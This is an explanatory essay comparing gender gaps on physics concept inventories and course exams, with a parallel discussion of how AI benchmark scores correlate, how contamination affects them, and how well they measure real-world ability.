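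Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If each subject required a separate ability, the drop should have been much larger. Model size is a plausible cause of this pattern. In *CogBattery* (2026), which covers 54 models, the main dimension of performance on psychological tests correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, so larger models seem to be better at most things. If a single ability accounts for nearly all performance, a gap between two models that tie on an index is probably due to chance or to the choice of tasks.

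A large general factor summarises the correlations between tests without explaining them. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share of the variation that one factor accounts for is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.73, which is Epoch AI's overall median, this gives 76%, almost the same as the figure for the 156 models. So anything that makes all the correlations positive will produce a general factor.

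Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025, describes two possible reasons for scores on different tasks to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would behave very differently in these two worlds if a developer stopped working on one of the abilities.

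The mix of models also matters. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. The choice of tests can change the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) describes three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicting results as a reason for caution, since no set of tests yet covers the relevant abilities.

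A general factor extracted from short questions may also be a poor measure of how well models do complete real-world tasks, which few benchmarks use. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, about 41% used tasks invented for the purpose and 37% used material such as exam-style questions. Only 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. These papers date from 2018 to 2024, and developers have since built more realistic benchmarks, but many of the factor analyses rely on benchmarks from that period.

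### A smaller second factor

Epoch AI also looked for variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The general component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. One other component was just large enough to stand out from random data.

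Models scored high on that smaller component if they did better than expected at "agentic" tasks, in which a model operates software or carries out a long series of actions, and worse than expected at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

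Like the leftover factor in Arkansas, Claudiness is uncorrelated with general performance because the method requires it to be. Both also separate groups that look similar on the general measure. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a bifactor model, which has the same structure:

score on an item = (weight × general ability) + (weight × ability specific to that benchmark) + error

Here too the specific abilities cannot correlate with the general one. *AI Cartography* adds that real human abilities are probably not separate in this way.

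Henderson and colleagues chose to hold calculation scores constant and then looked only at conceptual scores. Epoch AI held constant a weighted average of all its benchmarks, and the data determined which benchmark scores then moved in opposite directions. A high score on Claudiness therefore means a particular mixture of strengths and weaknesses, whereas a high score on the Arkansas factor means only doing better on conceptual questions than calculation scores predict.

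The evidence for Claudiness is also much weaker. The Arkansas factor rests on 1,407 students who answered every CSEM question. Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, and the five Claude models at the top are not independent observations, because successive Claude models have much in common. But the cause is easier to guess. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic deliberately made its models this way by concentrating on coding agents, and takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. As in Arkansas, the apparently separate ability may reflect what the test takers had practised.

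*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a later analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, does find a separate agentic ability in data up to August 2026. It uses item response theory, but gives each model four abilities instead of one and gives each benchmark a separate weight for each ability.

The axis for agentic work depends mainly on the Remote Labor Index, the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and a test called GBAEval. Another axis depends on science and mathematics questions. The remaining two cover abstract puzzles and older question-and-answer tests. These axes roughly separate narrow benchmarks from realistic tasks. The version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one.

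However, the four axes rest partly on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test taker and benchmark had a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The analysts had to assume that expert humans are at least as good as ordinary ones at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The test takers also included humans, and some puzzles that are easy for humans are hard for models. This alone would favour more than one axis.

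If agentic skill is partly separate from what an index measures, Fable 5.2 could tie with GPT-6.2 Astra on the index and still beat it on Epoch's work tasks. But if that skill were a single "realistic work" ability on which Claude models lead, it could not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx.

### Why a whole job is harder than its parts

Two models could also differ on long tasks without differing in kind of ability, because small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and it cannot go back to correct a mistake. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability

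0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

At 95% per step, the figure is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A benchmark of single steps would show a gap of 3 points between these two models, which is easy to mistake for a tie, but the gap on whole jobs would be 31 points.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. In practice, mistakes may cluster. If the weaker model got every step wrong on 5% of the jobs and every step right on the others, it would still be right on 95% of steps, but it would complete 95% of the jobs instead of 36%.

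Correcting mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. Suppose the 95% model detects and fixes four out of five of its errors. Only 1% of its steps then end in failure, so it completes 82% of the 20-step jobs (0.99²⁰). A 98% model that never checks its work completes 67%, even though it does better on single steps. Detecting one's own errors is arguably a separate ability, and a benchmark of short questions with one attempt each gives a model little chance to show it.

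The four-axis analysis adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. This suits an average over many questions, but a client who needs both a correct calculation and a readable report will reject work that fails on either. The analysts tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but they could not get it to converge.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) applies an all-or-nothing rule to scientific work. Its 56 projects were built by 42 physicists from their own research. For each project, an agent has to review the literature, choose a method, carry out the research and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are correct and the paper meets every requirement that the project's author considers essential. The researchers tested 22 models three times on each project, and the highest pass rate was 27% (46 of 168 attempts).

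Accumulated slips do not seem to be the main cause of the failures, although a model that got each of 20 independent steps right 94% of the time would pass about as often. You et al. had physicists read all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the leading agents' main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, rather than gaps in physics knowledge or errors in carrying out the work. Models' success on the Remote Labor Index also did not fall as projects got longer, as it would if slips were accumulating. Both results suggest that whole jobs require something that tests of their parts do not measure.

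### Mistakes that the test's writers did not foresee

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a concept test can also measure one thing in people and another in AI models. A short test works for people, they say, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. If everyone who misunderstands Newton's third law thinks that the bigger object pushes harder, the question about the truck and the car is enough to find them all.

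The researchers call a minimal set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding a keystone. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let f be any interpretation that a person might hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f(x) = f*(x) for every question x in S implies that f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. This inference can fail for a model, because it may misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

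They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as evidence that a model appeared to understand the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one correctly. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, they had an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so the models answered about 28% of them incorrectly.

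These results show that models can define concepts about equally well but differ widely in how well they use them. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so the definitions barely separated the seven models. When the models had to produce an example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 62%, a difference of about three standard errors.

These figures may not apply to current models, since all seven models tested are now well out of date. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give the same tasks to people, but relied on examples of failures that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. A single correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding, though the models' later performance improved only modestly when they had to use the concept correctly some of the time as well.

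The formal argument is also compatible with benchmarks being useful. It shows that a concept test is sure to work for models if they misunderstand things exactly as people do. If their misunderstandings only partly overlap with people's, a high score is weaker evidence of understanding, but it may still be evidence. And a score on exam questions still predicts performance on other questions of the same kind.

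Potemkin understanding also does not imply that models only imitate surface patterns in text. For *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described invented languages to several models without examples of correct output. The rules often conflicted with the usual patterns of real languages, but the models' answers still moved in the direction the rules required, and a few matched the correct translation exactly. A model can therefore follow the meaning of an instruction in one task and fail to apply a concept in another.

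### Language models on physics tests

Researchers have now tested AI models on both concept inventories and exam questions in physics. The newest models get almost all ordinary exam problems right. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz et al., 2026) tested models on university exam problems, mostly calculations. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 85% in mechanics and in quantum mechanics but only 56% in electromagnetism. A year later, on a subset of the same problems, ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 98% and 100% in each subject and Gemini 3.0 Pro between 97% and 99%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), for which physicists regraded models' answers to harder questions, reports that the leading physics benchmarks are also nearly saturated.

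Scores on concept inventories still differed between some models at that time. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues gave three models a new 21-question inventory on relative motion. The questions were unpublished, so the models could not have seen them in training. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while 267 first-year physics students averaged 62%.

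These results resemble the physics finding about students less closely than they first appear to. A Gemini model and an OpenAI model were about 15 points apart on the inventory and nearly level on exam problems, but the two tests used different versions of the OpenAI model, and exam scores close to 100% leave little room for a gap. Tufino and colleagues had also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode to match the settings of earlier studies. With reasoning on, it scored 85% to 86%, and most of the inventory gap disappeared.

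GPT-5.2's errors on the inventory also had little to do with the concepts. On one question about adding velocities, about 84% of students were right, but GPT-5.2 misread the picture and was wrong on all 30 attempts. On another, the English translation used the word "comoving", which physicists associate with Einstein's theory of relativity. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer 97% of the time, but was right 80% of the time when the researchers changed the word to "attached". Students who were wrong chose several different wrong answers, while a model usually gave the same wrong answer each time.

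Earlier models had the same trouble with pictures. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues gave GPT-4o 54 inventories as images, in up to 35 languages. It answered 81% of text-only questions correctly but only 49% of those that required reading an image. Its FCI score ranged from 20% in Punjabi, no better than guessing, to 74% in Portuguese and Polish. The physics is the same in every language, so much of that variation reflects how well the model knows each one. A student's low FCI score usually comes from a misconception about force, but GPT-4o's could equally come from a misread diagram or a poor grasp of Punjabi.

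## The view that earlier preparation explains the gap

Men may do better on a concept inventory because more of them know some of its physics before the course begins. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) covers everyday motion and Newton's laws, which many students met in high school. A student who understood them then can use that knowledge on the inventory at the end of the course, regardless of how well the course was taught. A course exam tests what the instructor has just taught everyone, so earlier preparation should matter less. This explanation doesn't require a flaw in either test or a difference in ability between men and women.

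Scores from the mechanics course at Arkansas partly fit this account. Before the course, men averaged 44.3% on the FCI and women 31.3%, according to Henderson and colleagues. Women made up 23% of the class, but they were half of the students with six or fewer correct answers and only 6% of those with more than 16. During the course, women gained 35 points and men 30, and the gap shrank from 13 points to less than 8. The course seems to have taught women some physics that more of the men already knew, though men also had less room to improve.

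### Adjusting for what students already knew

*Characterizing the gender gap in introductory physics* (Kost, Pollock and Finkelstein, 2009) estimated how much of the inventory gap such differences account for. The researchers used regression, a method that can estimate the gap between men and women who match on other measures. In the mechanics course at the University of Colorado, men led by 10.7 points on the FMCE after teaching. The lead fell to 3.2 points when the researchers took account of students' FMCE scores before teaching, their math test scores, their attitudes to physics and the semester in which they took the course. Together, these factors accounted for 7.5 of the 10.7 points, or 70%.

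The first author's doctoral thesis gives the details. In it, Kost-Smith (2011), in *Characterizing, Modeling, and Addressing Gender Disparities in Introductory College Physics*, finds that the remaining gap depends on the pretest score:

remaining gap = 9.2 − 0.2 × pretest score

At the average pretest score of 30.3%, men lead by a little over 3 points. The formula puts women ahead at pretest scores above 46%, but only 8% of the women in the sample scored over 45%, so there is little evidence about that range. The analysis covers only the 1,027 students with complete records, out of 3,728 who enrolled, and those 1,027 had better course grades than average.

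Pretest scores account for more of the gap than math scores and attitudes combined. Men averaged 10.2 points higher on the pretest, and each pretest point predicted about 0.63 points on the test after teaching, so the pretest accounts for about 6.4 points of the later gap. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for math scores and 0.5 for attitudes. These figures are approximate because the averages come from a larger group of students than the regression does.

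Kost-Smith also sorted students into five groups of about 420 by pretest score. Within each group, men's and women's scores did not differ significantly after teaching. But men were ahead in all five groups, which would happen only one time in 32 if men and women were equally likely to be ahead in each. Men and women differed more in their pretest scores, with 58% of the women and 35% of the men in the lowest two groups.

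High school physics courses explain much less than the pretest. About 89% of the men and 80% of the women had taken at least a year of physics. Women who had done so scored 14 points higher on the FMCE after teaching than women who had not. If women had taken high school physics as often as men, and each extra woman had gained the full 14 points, the women's average would have risen by

0.09 × 14 ≈ 1.3 points

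That is about an eighth of the gap. Men also led by 9 points among students who had all taken high school physics, and the number of years they had taken added nothing to the regression once the pretest was included. But years of physics is a crude measure of preparation. Kost-Smith cites evidence that students whose high school classes covered fewer topics in more depth earned better grades in college physics, so two students who each took a year may be very differently prepared.

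Madsen and colleagues report that men led by 6.8 points on the BEMA in the electricity course at Colorado, and that a similar regression accounted for 4.2 of those points. The regression's predictors included students' FMCE scores at the end of the mechanics course.

### Whether the head start carries over to exams

In *The impact of incoming preparation and demographics on performance in Physics I*, Salehi, Burkholder and colleagues (2019) applied the same reasoning to final exams at three American universities. They measured preparation by scores on the math section of a college admission test and on a concept inventory given before the course. The table shows men's lead on the exam in standard deviations.

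| University | No adjustment | Adjusted for math | Adjusted for math and pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly selective, east coast | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Highly selective, west coast | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Large public | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Adjusting for math scores barely changed the gap, but adjusting for pretest scores removed nearly all of it. The evidence is strongest at the public university, where the standard error of 0.04 rules out a remaining lead of much more than 0.1. On the east coast the standard error was 0.10, so a remaining lead of 0.2 is still possible. The two measures together explained only 20% to 30% of the differences among individual students, but they could still explain almost all of the difference between the two groups' averages.

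Salehi and colleagues conclude that these courses have a preparation gap rather than a gender gap. They make no claim about inventory scores after teaching, because so many students scored near the maximum that different statistical methods gave different answers. Their result therefore applies to exam gaps and does not explain why exams and inventories diverge.

In fact, it makes the divergence harder to explain. If men's head start produces a gap on the exam as well, preparation can cause a divergence only by mattering more on the inventory. The size of the gap that it should produce on either test is roughly

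gap on a test = gap in preparation × strength of the link between preparation and that test

The Arkansas mechanics course shows the problem clearly. Women began 13 points behind on the FCI, yet they averaged 78.7% on the course exams and men 77.2%. Henderson and colleagues' regressions make it possible to estimate what the exam gap should have been. When they predicted FCI scores after teaching, each exam point was worth 0.84 FCI points. After they added the pretest, an exam point was worth 0.65 and a pretest point 0.37. Among students of the same gender, one more exam point therefore went with (0.84 − 0.65) / 0.37, or about 0.51, more pretest points. The standard deviations were about 13 points on the exams and 17 on the pretest, so in the other direction each pretest point went with

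0.51 × 13² / 17² ≈ 0.3 exam points

A 13-point deficit on the pretest should then have left women about 4 points behind on the exams, but they were 1.5 points ahead. Women in this course must have had some advantage on exams, other than preparation in physics, that offset their weaker start.

Better study habits among women could be one reason the gap vanishes on the exam. At Colorado, women arrived with higher high school grades than men (3.74 against 3.55 on a four-point scale), and those grades had almost no correlation with FMCE scores after teaching. If steady work helps more on an exam about the term's material than on a concept inventory, it could cancel men's head start on the exam but not on the inventory. This is still a guess, because the Arkansas analysis doesn't include high school grades.

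### What a pretest score measures

Calling a pretest score "preparation" already assumes part of the answer. Weissman (2020), in *Comment on "Demographic gaps or preparation gaps?"*, objects that Salehi and colleagues have no evidence that preparation matters more than other differences between students. Any fairly stable trait that affects both the pretest and the exam, such as interest in physics or talent, would produce the same figures. The pretest score would still predict the exam score, and the gender gap would still disappear when researchers controlled for the pretest score.

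Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, relies on a finding in the original study. At the west coast university, men and women had taken advanced, regular or no high school physics in the same proportions, yet their pretest scores differed. Salehi and colleagues had expected their coursework to differ too. American boys and girls mostly attend the same schools, so courses with the same name were mostly the same courses. The most obvious form of preparation therefore appeared to be equal.

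*On Policy Recommendations from Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (Weissman, 2021) sets out the argument with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The data from the three universities support the part of the diagram that runs from pretest to exam. The dispute is about what lies between gender and the pretest, where the researchers had measured only high school courses.

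A related mistake is to conclude that gender makes no difference when its coefficient falls to zero. Weissman illustrates this with smoking, in a criticism of another physics education paper. A study that controls for tar in the lungs may find that smoking has little effect on cancer, because smoking causes cancer through the tar. Similarly, if girls get less encouragement in school physics and so learn less of it, controlling for the pretest removes the gender gap without showing that gender was irrelevant.

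Weissman is right that the regressions cannot distinguish preparation from other lasting traits. Salehi and colleagues concede the general point, calling their measures "admittedly crude proxies" and accepting that an unknown factor might lower both scores. But Weissman's 2020 comment goes too far in calling equal coursework strong evidence against preparation in the ordinary sense. Students also learn about motion outside class, and a selective university admits an unusual set of students. At Colorado, women were less likely than men to have taken high school physics. The 2021 paper claims only that coursework does not account for the difference between men and women.

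Burkholder and Salehi, two members of the original team, came closest to a reply in *Exploring the pre-instruction gender gap in physics* (2022), which examined 366 students at a private, highly selective university in the western United States. Men led by 0.48 standard deviations on the FMCE before teaching. Each standard deviation of extra high school physics courses raised pretest scores by about 0.31, but these courses didn't explain the gap. Men and women had taken equal numbers of them, so the gap was still 0.48 after the researchers controlled for them.

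This supports Weissman on coursework. Burkholder and Salehi then attributed about 0.06 of the 0.48 to women's higher test anxiety and 0.03 to a weaker sense of belonging. Most of the pretest gap remained unexplained. If anxiety lowers women's pretest scores, those scores partly measure how students react to tests, so researchers who use them to control for preparation also control for some of that reaction.

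Their figures also bear on why the gap differs between concept tests and exams. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the pretest tended to score 0.52 standard deviations higher on the final exam, so the pretest gap of 0.48 would predict an exam gap of about 0.25 (0.48 × 0.52). The actual exam gap was 0.22. At Colorado, the correlation between FMCE scores before and after teaching was 0.56, which is only slightly higher than 0.52. The two figures come from different universities and different calculations, but they suggest that a head start helps almost as much on an exam as on a concept inventory, and so would produce similar gaps on both.

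Critiques like Weissman's have had some effect on the field. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer written in response to a call for one, introduces physics education researchers to methods that other fields already use to draw causal conclusions without an experiment.

### Dividing up the FCI gap

Henderson and colleagues made the most careful attempt to weigh preparation against unfair questions and academic performance as explanations for the gap. Their mechanics sample was the 3,663 Arkansas students (2,838 men and 825 women) who had taken the FCI twice and had exam averages available. After teaching, men averaged 73.9% on the FCI and women 66.2%.

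The researchers added three adjustments one at a time and recorded how much each changed men's lead. They first compared men and women with equal exam averages, then replaced the full FCI with the 19 questions that had passed the fairness checks, and finally compared students who also had equal pretest scores.

| Comparison | Men's lead (points) | Part explained by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Full FCI, all students | 7.76 | |
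| Full FCI, equal exam averages | 9.07 | −1.31 (academic performance) |
| 19 fair questions, equal exam averages | 5.96 | 3.11 (unfair questions) |
| 19 fair questions, equal exam averages and pretests | 2.65 | 3.31 (preparation) |

The last 2.65 points are unexplained. The first step is negative because women did better on the exams. A woman with the same exam average as a man ranks slightly lower among women than he does among men, so matching on exams widens the gap.

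Henderson and colleagues report that unfair questions account for 30% of the gender gap, but 3.11 is 40% of 7.76. The percentages differ because one of the four parts is negative. To draw a chart in which every part has a positive size, the researchers dropped the minus sign and added up the sizes:

1.31 + 3.11 + 3.31 + 2.65 = 10.38

Dividing 3.11 by 10.38 gives 30%, which is reasonable for a chart but is not a share of the gap between men and women. As shares of the actual gap, the parts are −17% for academic performance, 40% for unfair questions, 43% for preparation and 34% unexplained, which add up to 100%.

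The choice of denominator also explains most of an apparent disagreement with the earlier fairness study, which attributed about half of the gap to unfair questions. Henderson and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the adjustment for exam performance, but that adjustment barely changes how much the gap shrinks when only the fair questions are used. The gap shrinks by 3.28 points without the adjustment (from 7.76 to 4.48) and by 3.11 points with it. Most of the fall in the share attributed to unfair questions, from 42% to 30%, comes from dividing by 10.38 instead of 7.76.

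Among students who did equally well on the exams, men led on the FCI by 9.07. This figure is a better starting point for explaining the divergence between the two tests than the gap on either one, because it measures how much the FCI favours men relative to the exam. Unfair questions account for 34% of it, preparation accounts for 36%, and 29% is unexplained.

These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the researchers had compared students with equal pretest scores before removing the unfair questions, the lead would have fallen from 9.07 to 3.98. Preparation would then have accounted for 5.1 points and the unfair questions for 1.3. The two causes overlap, perhaps because some questions that look unfair cover physics that more men already knew. Part of the difference may also arise because the researchers cut the pretest to 10 questions for the adjusted version. A shorter test measures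 preparation less accurately, so controlling for it removes less of the gap. If the pretest does measure preparation, then preparation accounts for between 3.3 and 5.1 of the 9.07 points.

### Where the pretest explains almost nothing

The same method gives very different results for other inventories. In the next table, a minus sign again means that an adjustment widened men's lead. Academic performance means the exam average in the two Arkansas samples and the score on an admission test in math in the others.

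| Sample | Gap (points) | Academic performance | Unfair questions | Preparation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCI, Arkansas | 7.76 | −1.31 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| FMCE, western university | 14.49 | 1.69 | 2.45 | 5.75 | 4.60 |
| FMCE, eastern university | 11.99 | −0.11 | 1.14 | 3.49 | 7.47 |
| CSEM, Arkansas | 6.14 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 5.92 |
| CSEM, eastern university | 5.51 | −0.26 | −0.40 | 2.50 | 3.67 |

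In the Arkansas electricity course, where the concept test differs most clearly from the exams, preparation accounts for only half a point of the gap, leaving nearly all of it unexplained. One reason is a floor effect on the CSEM pretest, where women in particular scored little better than they would have by guessing.

Henderson and colleagues list other weaknesses of the pretest. It has few questions on mechanics, which students need to reason about electric forces, and it measures only what students remember that day. Someone who learned a topic two years ago and forgot it will usually relearn it faster than someone who never studied it, but both may get the same pretest score.

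To measure preparation better, the researchers added students' inventory scores from the end of the mechanics course. The unexplained part of the gap fell from 6.94 points to 5.51 among 1,073 Arkansas students who had taken both courses, and from 4.06 to 1.95 among 1,788 at the eastern university. The researchers suspect that with better measures, preparation would explain still more of the gap.

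They argue that anxiety or fear of confirming a stereotype should affect every question on an exam, but men and women in this course tied on the calculations. If those pressures are not responsible and the remaining CSEM questions are fair, the unexplained gap probably comes from preparation that the pretest missed.

The extra evidence is ambiguous, however, because the added measure is another multiple-choice concept inventory, taken after teaching. Anything that gives men an advantage on inventories in general would raise their scores on both the FCI and the CSEM, so controlling for one would shrink the gap on the other. Weissman's objection applies here too, since the fall from 4.06 to 1.95 shows that the two inventories share something, but not that they share a dependence on earlier learning. High school transcripts would be more informative, and Henderson and colleagues planned to collect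 them.

### Contamination and practice in AI models

For an AI model, preparation is its training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, and many benchmarks are on the public web, so the training data may include questions later used to test the model, which is called contamination. A developer can also train a model on thousands of questions written in the style of a benchmark without using any of the real ones.

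A student's preparation is usually real knowledge. Someone who learned Newton's third law at high school can apply it to two skaters as well as to a truck and a car. A model that has memorised the answer to a published question may fail when someone changes the numbers, and then its score overstates its ability. Training a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's falls between real knowledge and memorisation. It may teach the model school mathematics in general, or only the kind that the benchmark's writers tended to choose.

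Newly written questions can separate these cases. The evaluator writes questions on the same topics and at the same difficulty as the old ones, keeps them away from the developers, and compares each model's scores on the two sets. Suppose that a model answers a share m of the published questions from memory and the rest by ability:

score on published questions = m + (1 − m) × score on new questions

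A model that gets 60% of new questions right and remembers a quarter of the published ones will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%, on the published set. If the new questions are no harder, the 10-point drop from the published set to the new one shows how much memory contributed.

Researchers at Scale AI ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They had people write GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems modelled on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen, so they had learned some arithmetic as well as memorized some answers.

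Contamination has since become a reason to retire benchmarks. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults whose automatic tests METR's maintainers had questioned. Its reasons were that many of the tasks its models still failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models from several companies, including its own, could reproduce details of the original fixes. A higher score could therefore mean a model had seen more of the answers in training.

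Evaluators have several ways to avoid testing models on questions from their training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute keep some of their tasks unpublished. Secrecy protects the tasks but prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. If a model does worse on a secret test than on a public one, it may have memorised the public one, or the secret test may be harder.

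Ulurmak and Kurban also report on a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the leading models well. This was true of 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. If leaked questions were the main reason scores bunch together, we might expect a larger difference, since older benchmarks have had more time to leak. Older benchmarks also tend to be easier for current models, which could explain the difference even if no questions had leaked.

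### Which models lose more on new questions

Contamination changes the gap between two models only if one loses more points than the other on new questions. Comparing their losses also removes much of the worry that the new questions differ in difficulty from the old ones, because both models face the same new questions.

Equal exposure to published questions can raise two models' scores by different amounts. Suppose one model would get 60% of new questions right and another 70%, and each remembers the answers to a quarter of the published ones. They would score 70% and 77.5% on the published questions, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. Memory helps the weaker model more because it would have got more of the remembered questions wrong. If only the weaker model had seen the answers, both would score 70%, and the 10-point difference would appear only when someone wrote new questions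 or gave the models real work.

Contamination therefore tends to produce ties on benchmarks and gaps elsewhere. Epoch AI's results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fit this pattern, but the physics finding does not.

Detecting an unequal loss takes a lot of questions. If two models score about 90% on 1,000 published and 1,000 new questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.95 points. The difference between the two losses combines four such scores:

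0.95 × √4 ≈ 1.9 points

Only a difference of almost 4 points would then be clearly more than luck, or less if both models tend to miss the same questions. Some model families exceeded this margin on GSM1k, losing up to 8 points while the leading models of 2024 lost almost none. Unequal losses therefore do happen, but the leading models differed little from one another.

OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified don't show whether earlier preparation explains the gaps between current models either. Models from competing companies had all been exposed to some of the fixes, and we can't tell which gained most without a matched set of new tasks. There is some evidence of unequal fitting among models that judge answers, where Skywork-Reward V2 stood out for agreeing with wrong answer keys.

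Contamination could explain the tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra only if it raised Astra's scores more than Fable's on the benchmarks in Epoch's index. Astra should then also do relatively badly on other new tasks, but it came first on GDPx, which had been public for only a few weeks. Unless the GDPx tasks happened to suit Astra particularly well, memorised answers are a poor explanation for its lower score on Epoch's work.

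Some models may still have had better preparation of a kind that builds skill, and testing them on new benchmark questions would not reveal it. A model trained intensively for coding, as Epoch AI believes Anthropic's models were, would do well on new coding tasks as well as old ones, just as a student who took a good high school physics course does well on problems the teacher never set. The resulting gap would reflect a real difference in skill, caused by what each company chose to teach its models.

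## The view that testing conditions and scoring explain the gap

Students usually take a concept inventory for little or no credit and a course exam for a large part of their grade. Some are anxious during tests, and women may also worry about confirming the stereotype that women are bad at physics. The instructor then combines exam scores with homework and group work into a course grade. Any of these factors could give men and women with the same knowledge different results.

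Many conditions affect everyone alike. If a tight time limit costs men and women 8 points each, both averages fall and the gap stays the same. A condition changes the gap only if its two effects differ:

change in men's lead = effect on men's average − effect on women's average

To explain the physics finding, a condition must also put women at a greater disadvantage on the inventory than on the exam.

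### Stakes and effort

Instructors often give credit for a good-faith attempt at an inventory, whatever the score, so students may not try hard. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that higher stakes slightly raise motivation and scores. Those studies adjusted for gender but did not test whether higher stakes affect men and women differently.

Low effort could produce the inventory gap only if women eased off more than men when a test doesn't count, and there is little sign that they do. At Colorado, women outscored men on homework and participation, where each piece of work earns very little credit.

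In Arkansas, the instructor graded the CSEM as a laboratory quiz. Quizzes made up 5% of the course grade, and with two a week, each was worth roughly 0.2%. Students took the other quizzes under the same conditions, yet men led by 3 points on the conceptual questions in those quizzes and by 6 on the CSEM. Low stakes can't explain why the CSEM gap was twice as large.

Research on exams suggests that higher stakes widen the gap. *High stakes exams inflate gender gap thus leading to systematic grading errors* (Webb and Paul, 2025) compared introductory physics exams with different weights. Men's lead rose from about zero at the lowest stakes to 0.23 standard deviations at higher stakes, and was about 50% larger still on final exams. Webb and Paul had earlier found that the gap disappeared when students could retake exams. *Reducing the weight of low exam scores may raise average grades* (2025)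 reports that they attributed this to retakes lowering the stakes of each exam.

This makes the physics finding hard to explain by stakes. If high stakes lower women's scores relative to men's, men should lead by more on the course exam than on the inventory, but they lead by less. Stakes may well affect exam scores, but then some other cause must outweigh their effect.

### Test anxiety

If stakes matter, test anxiety is the most likely reason. A student worrying about failure has less attention left for the physics, and women report more of this worry than men. In autumn 2016, Ballen, Salehi and colleagues collected data on 1,562 students in ten large sections of introductory biology. The World Economic Forum's *Exam anxiety could be holding women back in the sciences* (2017) reports that women scored lower than men on exams and higher on laboratory work, written assignments and low-stakes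 quizzes. Stanford News' *High-stakes exams can put female students at a disadvantage, Stanford researcher finds* adds that women with more anxiety got lower exam scores, while men's anxiety did not correlate with their scores.

*Gender Performance Gaps Across Different Assessment Methods and the Underlying Mechanisms* (2019) extends the research to 5,766 students at the University of Minnesota. In introductory physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science, men led on exams by 0.24 standard deviations. Women there reported anxiety 0.6 standard deviations higher than men's, and each standard deviation of anxiety went with a fall of 0.14 in women's exam scores. If women had been only as anxious as men, and if anxiety really causes the lower scores, women's average would have risen by

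0.6 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations

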